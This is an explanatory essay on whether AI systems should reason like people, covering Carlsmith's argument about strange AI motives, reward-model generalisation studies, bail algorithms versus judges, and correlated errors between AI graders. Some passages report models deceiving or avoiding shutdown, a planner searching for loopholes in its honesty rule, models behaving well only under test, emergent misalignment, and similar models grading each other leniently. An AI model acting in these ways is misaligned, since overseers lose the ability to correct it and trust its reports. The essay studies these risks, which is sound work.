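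Like some critics of the AI companies, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worries about strange minds. According to a summary by Pollak (2026) in *AI Intelligence Briefing*, Pachocki's September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* argues that AI is grown more than designed, so nobody can assume that its behaviour will follow human principles.

The list of bad cases is weaker evidence for strange drives than it looks, because people also flatter, cheat on tests and scheme to keep their positions. In a 2025 essay that preceded the talk, Carlsmith observes that when models of the time sought power or deceived people, they mostly did so for reasons a person could recognise, such as finishing the task or avoiding shutdown. He hadn't seen a model reason that it was alien to people and should therefore take over. He also thinks that anyone who counts the bad cases as evidence should count the many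 good ones, and a model's good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is evidence too.

### Can a strange mind still be safe?

Carlsmith wrote the essay before starting work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He considers it quite plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives. His main objection is that the argument depends on an AI that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can and doesn't accept correction. Almost any flaw in the goals of such an AI could be disastrous, and human-likeness wouldn't help much, since few of us would trust a person with that much power either. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely rather than build anything like this, and he believes this approach leaves far more room for error.

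He illustrates the point with two AIs. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. Even if honesty keeps the first AI from going rogue, schmonesty will fail to restrain the second if the two concepts lead to different behaviour in a situation where the AI could do serious harm. But they might differ only in odd hypothetical cases that never arise. Two honest people also disagree about some such cases, and we don't conclude that one of them is a liar.

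A system can judge differently from people and still be useful. Image classifiers, for example, often work well enough on new photographs, even though changes too small for people to notice can fool them. But they are a limited guide to AIs that plan, because a classifier doesn't choose its own inputs, while an AI that plans can search for the cases where its rule fails.

Suppose honesty and schmonesty disagree about one plan in 10,000. A system that considers one plan a day would come across a disagreement about once every 27 years. A system that searches a million plans for the most profitable one its rule permits would come across about 100, and the plans that mislead people without breaking the rule might well be the most profitable.

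A questioner at the talk raised the problem of search, and Carlsmith agreed that it is a reason to worry. He answered that a good rule should work as a filter. A system that rejects dishonest plans only has to classify them, which is like recognising a cat in a new photograph. Small errors in its concept of honesty would matter much more if it searched for the *most* honest plan, which is closer to drawing the most catlike picture possible. But he accepts that a system pursuing a distant goal may find a harmful route that the filter doesn't cover. This could happen even to an AI with perfectly human concepts, because its rule against lying might not cover every way of gaining power.

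Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, which supports the more modest argument for human-likeness. If we knew that a classifier recognised cats exactly as people do, we would have more confidence in its answer to any new picture. He thinks developers can also gain confidence by training models in various ways and studying how they behave on new inputs. None of this works on a model that deliberately behaves well during tests, so developers have to rule that out separately.

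This is less reassuring the more the AI's real situations differ from its tests. Carlsmith hopes that developers can test a model thoroughly at a fixed level of ability and only then give it more freedom, which he compares to getting to know someone before giving them an important job. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become much more capable and gain many new options. If they are right, past success is much weaker evidence of how it will behave. A review in Lawfare calls their central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Carlsmith says that relying on superintelligent AIs with strange drives to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, and he wants AI researchers to help find an alternative before anyone has to try it.

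### Human-like in the wrong way

Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, even if no person has those motives. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would qualify, provided it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. Such an AI could be predictable and still be dangerous. So evidence that a model shares our concepts, even if it extended from vision networks to language models, would support the claim that the model is predictable, but wouldn't show that its motives are good.

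Scores on reasoning tasks are even weaker evidence of motives. An honest clerk and a con artist may both neglect the proportions in the taxi puzzle, so an employer couldn't use it to choose between them. Similar behaviour can also have different causes. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same website as the other pages by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that an AI could estimate the value of new information and seek it out without anything like the human instinct of curiosity. In an experiment with slot machines, it might explore just as a curious person does.

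Some human motives are also undesirable in an AI. Many developers want an AI that lets people correct it and shut it down, but people resist being brainwashed or killed. Carlsmith thinks models might acquire human-like characters from the text they learn from. If they do, they may also acquire human objections to being treated as a tool. A model that accepted shutdown calmly would be less like a person but closer to how these developers want it to reason.

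Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found that reward models resembled people in unwanted ways. A reward model predicts which of two answers is better, and developers use its scores to train an assistant. Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. The models initially seemed to generalise very well. After training on Python programming, one with 30 billion weights chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time.

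They then tested reward models on examples designed to separate following instructions from sounding like a person. A simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids answering in capitals, but adds that answering in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often preferred the answer in capitals. They also favoured answers containing common human misconceptions and reasoning errors, and preferred accurate answers even when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones.

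Clymer and colleagues suspect the models had learned to recognise the sort of character who appears in internet text. As evidence, they compared the 30-billion-weight reward model with a simple rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable to the base model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the right answer on only 66%. However, the rule's success on the training examples hardly predicted how often the two would make the same mistakes later, so the reward models probably weren't just following it. Clymer and colleagues think features common in internet text may simply be easier for a model to pick up, but they call their evidence for this weak.

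Larger models did no better on the examples designed to expose such failures. The best of seven training methods was close to chance, or below it, on 6 of the 15 hardest combinations. These models were small by today's standards, and preferring an answer about earning $100 is not the same as taking a bribe. But the experiment shows that training on good answers can produce a preference for human-like ones, and that ordinary tests may not reveal the difference.

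Later work on "emergent misalignment" suggests something similar about models that write their own answers. Researchers trained models to produce bad code, and the models began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Carlsmith reads this as the model inferring what sort of person would write such code and then playing that person. By contrast, Jagadeesh and colleagues reported that training a model on well-behaved conversations about health improved its scores on unrelated tests. If these results have a common cause, training that brings out a human-like character can spread good or bad behaviour to unrelated tasks, depending on the character.

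### Comparing human-likeness with safety directly

The experiments on vision networks and reward models did not test whether a more human-like assistant is safer. A direct study would run both psychological experiments and safety tests on many language models, then check whether the scores are correlated. CogGym already provides human-likeness scores for 50 models. With 50 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the real threshold would be higher because models from the same developer have so much in common.

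The models a study includes could determine its result. A study that mixed base models with assistants might find that human-like models are less safe only because post-training slightly lowers human-likeness while teaching models to behave safely. Differences in ability could instead make human-like models look safer, if more capable models both match people better on everyday questions and follow safety rules more reliably.

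There is also no single safety score to compare human-likeness with. If safety tests correlate as weakly as those that Jagadeesh and colleagues compared, about 0.11 on average, no single measure of human-likeness could have a correlation much above $\sqrt{0.11}$, or 0.33, with all of them. A study would need to report each kind of behaviour separately.

Comparing copies of one model would avoid several of these problems. Running psychological experiments on the 150 small models that Chang and colleagues tested for refusals would show whether the more human-like ones refuse more, without differences in size or training data affecting the comparison. For the insurer, a more specific test would be cheaper and probably more informative. The insurer could present each variant with a claimant who doesn't know about the appeal deadline and see which variants mention it.

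## When is it better for a machine not to reason like a person?

There are four main reasons to want a machine that reasons differently from people. The task may call for a different approach, people may be bad at it, the machine may be there to catch people's mistakes, or it may find something people have missed.

### Lemons and limes

Ritter and colleagues' warning about fruit concerns networks that learn a category from a single picture. Say a developer labels one picture of a lemon lying on its side and one of a lime standing on end. The next picture shows a lime lying on its side, which matches the labelled lemon in shape and the labelled lime in colour. The networks in their study went by shape about 96% of the time on pictures from the web, so most of them would probably call the new lime a lemon. A developer who reuses someone else's network could easily miss this.

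But people don't sort fruit by shape alone. They prefer shape mostly when learning names for unfamiliar objects, and they use colour to separate lemons from limes. A network that matched people on fruit would also use colour. The example is therefore a good argument against choosing a network for one human tendency measured on other objects, but not against choosing one that matches people on the task itself. Protein folding is a better example, because people can't predict it by eye and so there is no human performance worth matching.

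### Experts against formulas

People can do some tasks, but not very well. Psychologists have long compared two ways of making predictions about patients, students or prisoners: clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the case and reaches a conclusion, and mechanical prediction, in which a formula combines the information in the same way every time. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) pooled studies of both methods in human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts seem to be good at collecting information but worse at combining it.

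A model trained to match the experts would have the same weakness. ChatGPT showed human-like biases in nearly half of the 18 tests described in Neuroscience News' *AI Thinks Like Us*, although it avoided the mistake that people make in the taxi puzzle.

The best-known modern comparison is Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of American bail decisions. A judge decides whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on what the person is likely to do if released. The researchers trained an algorithm made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. In their simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime.

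Such figures are hard to verify because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. D'Amour (2025) gives an example from a lender in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. When a loan officer approved a loan that the program would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the program would have approved, there is no repayment record.

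Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. For example, one judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and another 80, with chance determining which judge hears a case. The algorithm starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. The remaining 80 really were released, so the researchers can compare crime among them with crime among the strict judge's 80. But this works only when the algorithm jails more people than the lenient judge. The researchers needed further assumptions to estimate what would happen if it released people the judges had jailed.

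Judges also know things that the algorithm doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in the courts, write the two predictions as

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{machine}}=f(X)\qquad\hat{Y}_{\text{human}}=g(X,U,\varepsilon)$$

Here $X$ is the recorded information, such as age and earlier convictions. $U$ is what only the judge notices, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and $\varepsilon$ is any uninformative influence on the judge, such as tiredness. $U$ improves the judge's decisions and $\varepsilon$ makes them worse. The judge may also combine the facts in $X$ less consistently than an algorithm does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between judges and algorithms have given mixed results.

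The most serious challenge to the algorithms comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw the score and a recommendation either to release the defendant without a deposit or to demand cash bail. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge at predicting both failure to appear in court and new violent crime. This held under any assumption about how defendants with unknown outcomes would have behaved.

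The algorithm may have done worse partly because it was stricter. In the cases without a recommendation, the judge demanded cash bail 25% of the time, while the algorithm would have done so 36% of the time. A stricter rule more often makes the mistake of demanding money from people who would have behaved well, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as accurately. The Public Safety Assessment is also much simpler than the algorithm in the 2018 study, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

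In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate to remove the difference in strictness. When judges overrode the algorithm because they disagreed with it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. In that setting, whatever the judges noticed about a defendant seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

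A more complicated formula isn't necessarily better, and human psychology may still be useful in designing formulas. *Psychological AI* (2023) points out that COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 undisclosed variables, predicts no more accurately than online workers with little or no experience of the task. It recommends borrowing the human habit of ignoring detail. A program selects the useful factors, calculates a weight for each and then rounds the weights. Rounding loses precision, but exact weights partly reflect chance patterns in the old data, so the rounded version may predict new cases better. The resulting rule ignores detail as people do, but it doesn't have to repeat their mistakes. Rounding doesn't guarantee a good rule, though, since the Public Safety Assessment appears to use rounded weights too.

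### Checking someone else's work

Even where people and machines are equally good, it can be useful for them to fail in different places. Imagine an inspector who misses 10% of faulty welds and a machine that also misses 10%. If $r$ is the correlation between their misses, the share of faults that both miss is

$$0.1\times 0.1+r\times 0.1\times 0.9$$

When the misses are unrelated, $r$ is 0 and both miss only 1% of the faults. When $r$ is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. When $r$ is 1, they miss the same faults, so the machine catches no additional ones.

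For two equally accurate decision-makers, $r$ equals their error consistency. On the texture pictures described earlier, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a standard network. With those values, two human inspectors would both miss about 4.0% of the faults, while a person and a network would both miss about 1.6%. These figures are only rough, because error consistency may be different for welds. But a developer who selected the network for human-likeness would give up some of this reduction in shared misses.

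A checker can be useful even if it is fairly inaccurate. If the machine misses 40% of the faults but its misses are unrelated to the inspector's, together they miss 4%. With a more accurate machine that shares half the inspector's blind spots, they miss 5.5%. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when they combined the answers of people and networks on a difficult picture-classification task. A person paired with a network could do better than two people or two networks, even when one partner was less accurate, provided the gap in accuracy wasn't too large. How large it could be depended on how strongly the partners' confidence was correlated.

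Developers increasingly use one language model to grade or train another, and the same arithmetic applies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends error consistency to account for which wrong answer a model gives and the probability it assigns to each option. The researchers had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher grades to models whose answers resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

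Differences between models also helped in training. When a small model labelled examples for a larger one to learn from, the larger one improved by 7.4 percentage points on average, and it gained more on tasks where the two had started out less alike. Yet Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers don't know how to make a model less similar without also making it worse. If they are right, a second strong model may not catch what the first one misses.

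The main objection is that human-machine teams often don't benefit from making different mistakes. In the Wisconsin trial, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the error rate stayed the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and judges often override it. To benefit, a team has to know which partner is right in each case. Steyvers and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical model, but a judge has to combine them by intuition. People also tend to trust a system more when it agrees with them, as the civilians in the triage study did, so they may well dismiss a checker when its disagreement is most useful.

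Disagreement can also lead the factory to set aside more good welds. Suppose the inspector and the machine each reject 10% of good welds, and the factory sets aside any weld that either rejects. It sets aside 19% of the good welds if their mistakes are unrelated, but 14.5% if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5.

### Finding something new

People may also learn from a machine's unfamiliar reasoning. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from it that strong players didn't already have. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from the alternatives. They kept the patterns that contained information missing from human games and could be taught to another AI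 through examples.

They then gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions and tested them on new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move slightly weakened the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Schut and colleagues suggest that people miss such plans because they learn general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, which AlphaZero never had to learn.

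The evidence for teaching is weaker than the percentages make it look. The four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. One player chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle on the same theme afterwards.

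A much bigger discovery came in October 2026, when OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture produced by one of its models. The conjecture, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains, concerns a problem about satisfying many constraints at once. It states roughly that the problem can be extremely hard even if you accept a poor approximation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which was neither of the two she would have expected. Such a code spreads information out so that a few spot checks can reveal an error. She also found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

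Hardly anyone understood the proof at the time. This mattered less than it would in a court or a hospital, because a program called Lean had checked every step. People only needed to confirm that the formal statement matched what they meant. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results released with the proof, marks which results have been checked this way. Mathematicians have to read the proofs of the others, so a strange argument is a burden there.

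However, it isn't clear that strange reasoning was necessary. Moshkovitz still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says that to find that solution, a person would have had to spend a long time trying to prove Erdős wrong, think of moving the problem into another branch of mathematics, and know that branch well. The tools had been standard in that branch for decades. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and wide technical knowledge, which a machine that reasoned like a very patient mathematician could also have.

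AlphaZero's training rewarded winning, and a theorem prover has to produce correct proofs, but neither was selected for reasoning strangely. A developer who wants discoveries can select for results alone. Also selecting for human-like reasoning might well filter out some of the best ideas.

### Explaining a decision and answering for it

People sometimes need a decision to be explained as well as accurate. A defendant may want to know why the court demanded bail, and to challenge the reason if it is wrong. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022), a review of methods for predicting reoffending, warns that opaque models could undermine transparency and fairness in the courts. It recommends systems that show how much each factor affected the result.

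A method that doesn't resemble human reasoning can still be easy to check. No judge adds up points for nine facts, but a lawyer can check such a sum and notice that one of the convictions belongs to somebody else. A large network trained to decide exactly as judges do would be much more human-like but much harder to question. Judges themselves can't always give the true reasons for their decisions, which may be affected by tiredness. However, a points formula can't take account of a fact it doesn't include, such as a defendant's unusual but excellent reason for missing a court date.

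People can also anticipate a machine's decisions more easily when it uses familiar concepts. But a simple formula is predictable too, so this is mainly an argument against systems that are both complex and unfamiliar.

People may also want a machine to act differently from how they would act themselves. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a version of the trolley problem in which the decision-maker was either a human or a robot. People more strongly expected the robot to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed it more than the human if it didn't. A robot built to copy human choices could therefore attract more blame than a person for the same decision. The participants were judging an imaginary robot in a short story, and might feel differently about a real one. Still, a developer who wants to build an acceptable moral decision-maker should ask people how the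 machine ought to act, as well as recording how they act themselves.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) found that people label the same things differently when asked about a fact than when asked whether something breaks a rule. A model trained on factual labels may therefore be a poor substitute for human judgement about whether a rule has been broken. The same study notes that courts already use predictions of reoffending, which concern facts, to help decide bail and sentencing. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle whether a 35% chance of reoffending is high enough to justify jailing someone, because somebody has to choose the cut-off on moral grounds.

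### Which kind of machine for which job

The case for unfamiliar reasoning is strongest when answers are easy to check. For formal proofs, a developer should choose the system that proves the most, regardless of how human its reasoning looks. A new chess plan is also easy to test by playing it. Predictions used in bail decisions are much harder to test, because a person kept in jail has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. When answers can't be checked, the developer has to rely on how the system reaches them, so it becomes more valuable to have a method people can inspect, such as a human way of reasoning or a short formula.

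The choice also depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 welds are faulty, and two machines each miss 10% of the faults and reject 10% of the good welds. The first machine's mistakes are unrelated to the inspector's, while the second's have a correlation of 0.5 with them. On average, about two fewer faults get past both machine and inspector with the first machine, but the factory sets aside about 43 more good welds. The first machine is therefore the better choice only if a missed fault costs more than 19 times as much as a false alarm, which is probably the case for a gas pipeline but not for a garden gate.

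Finally, the answer depends on what the machine is for. If the insurer's system *replaces* the people who handle taxi claims, nobody is left to catch its mistakes. The insurer should choose the variant that most reliably follows the intended reasoning, which includes asking for repair records when the evidence is thin. The insurer should also give claimants a way to appeal to a person. Reasoning like a person is useful here mainly because it makes the remaining mistakes easier to anticipate.

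A system that *advises* the handlers should be good at the judgments they tend to get wrong, for example by taking account of how rare blue cabs are. It also has to give reasons a handler can follow, since a correct answer is no use if the handler overrides it. The insurer can test whether the advice helps by showing it in a random half of cases, as in Wisconsin.

If the system only *checks* finished claims, the insurer should look at what it catches that the handlers miss. Suppose the handlers miss 10% of bad decisions. One variant also misses 10%, but the handlers would miss over half of the same ones, so more than 5% of bad decisions go undetected. Another variant misses 20%, but its misses are independent of the handlers', so only 2% go undetected. A developer who ranked the two variants by accuracy or by human-likeness would pick the wrong one.
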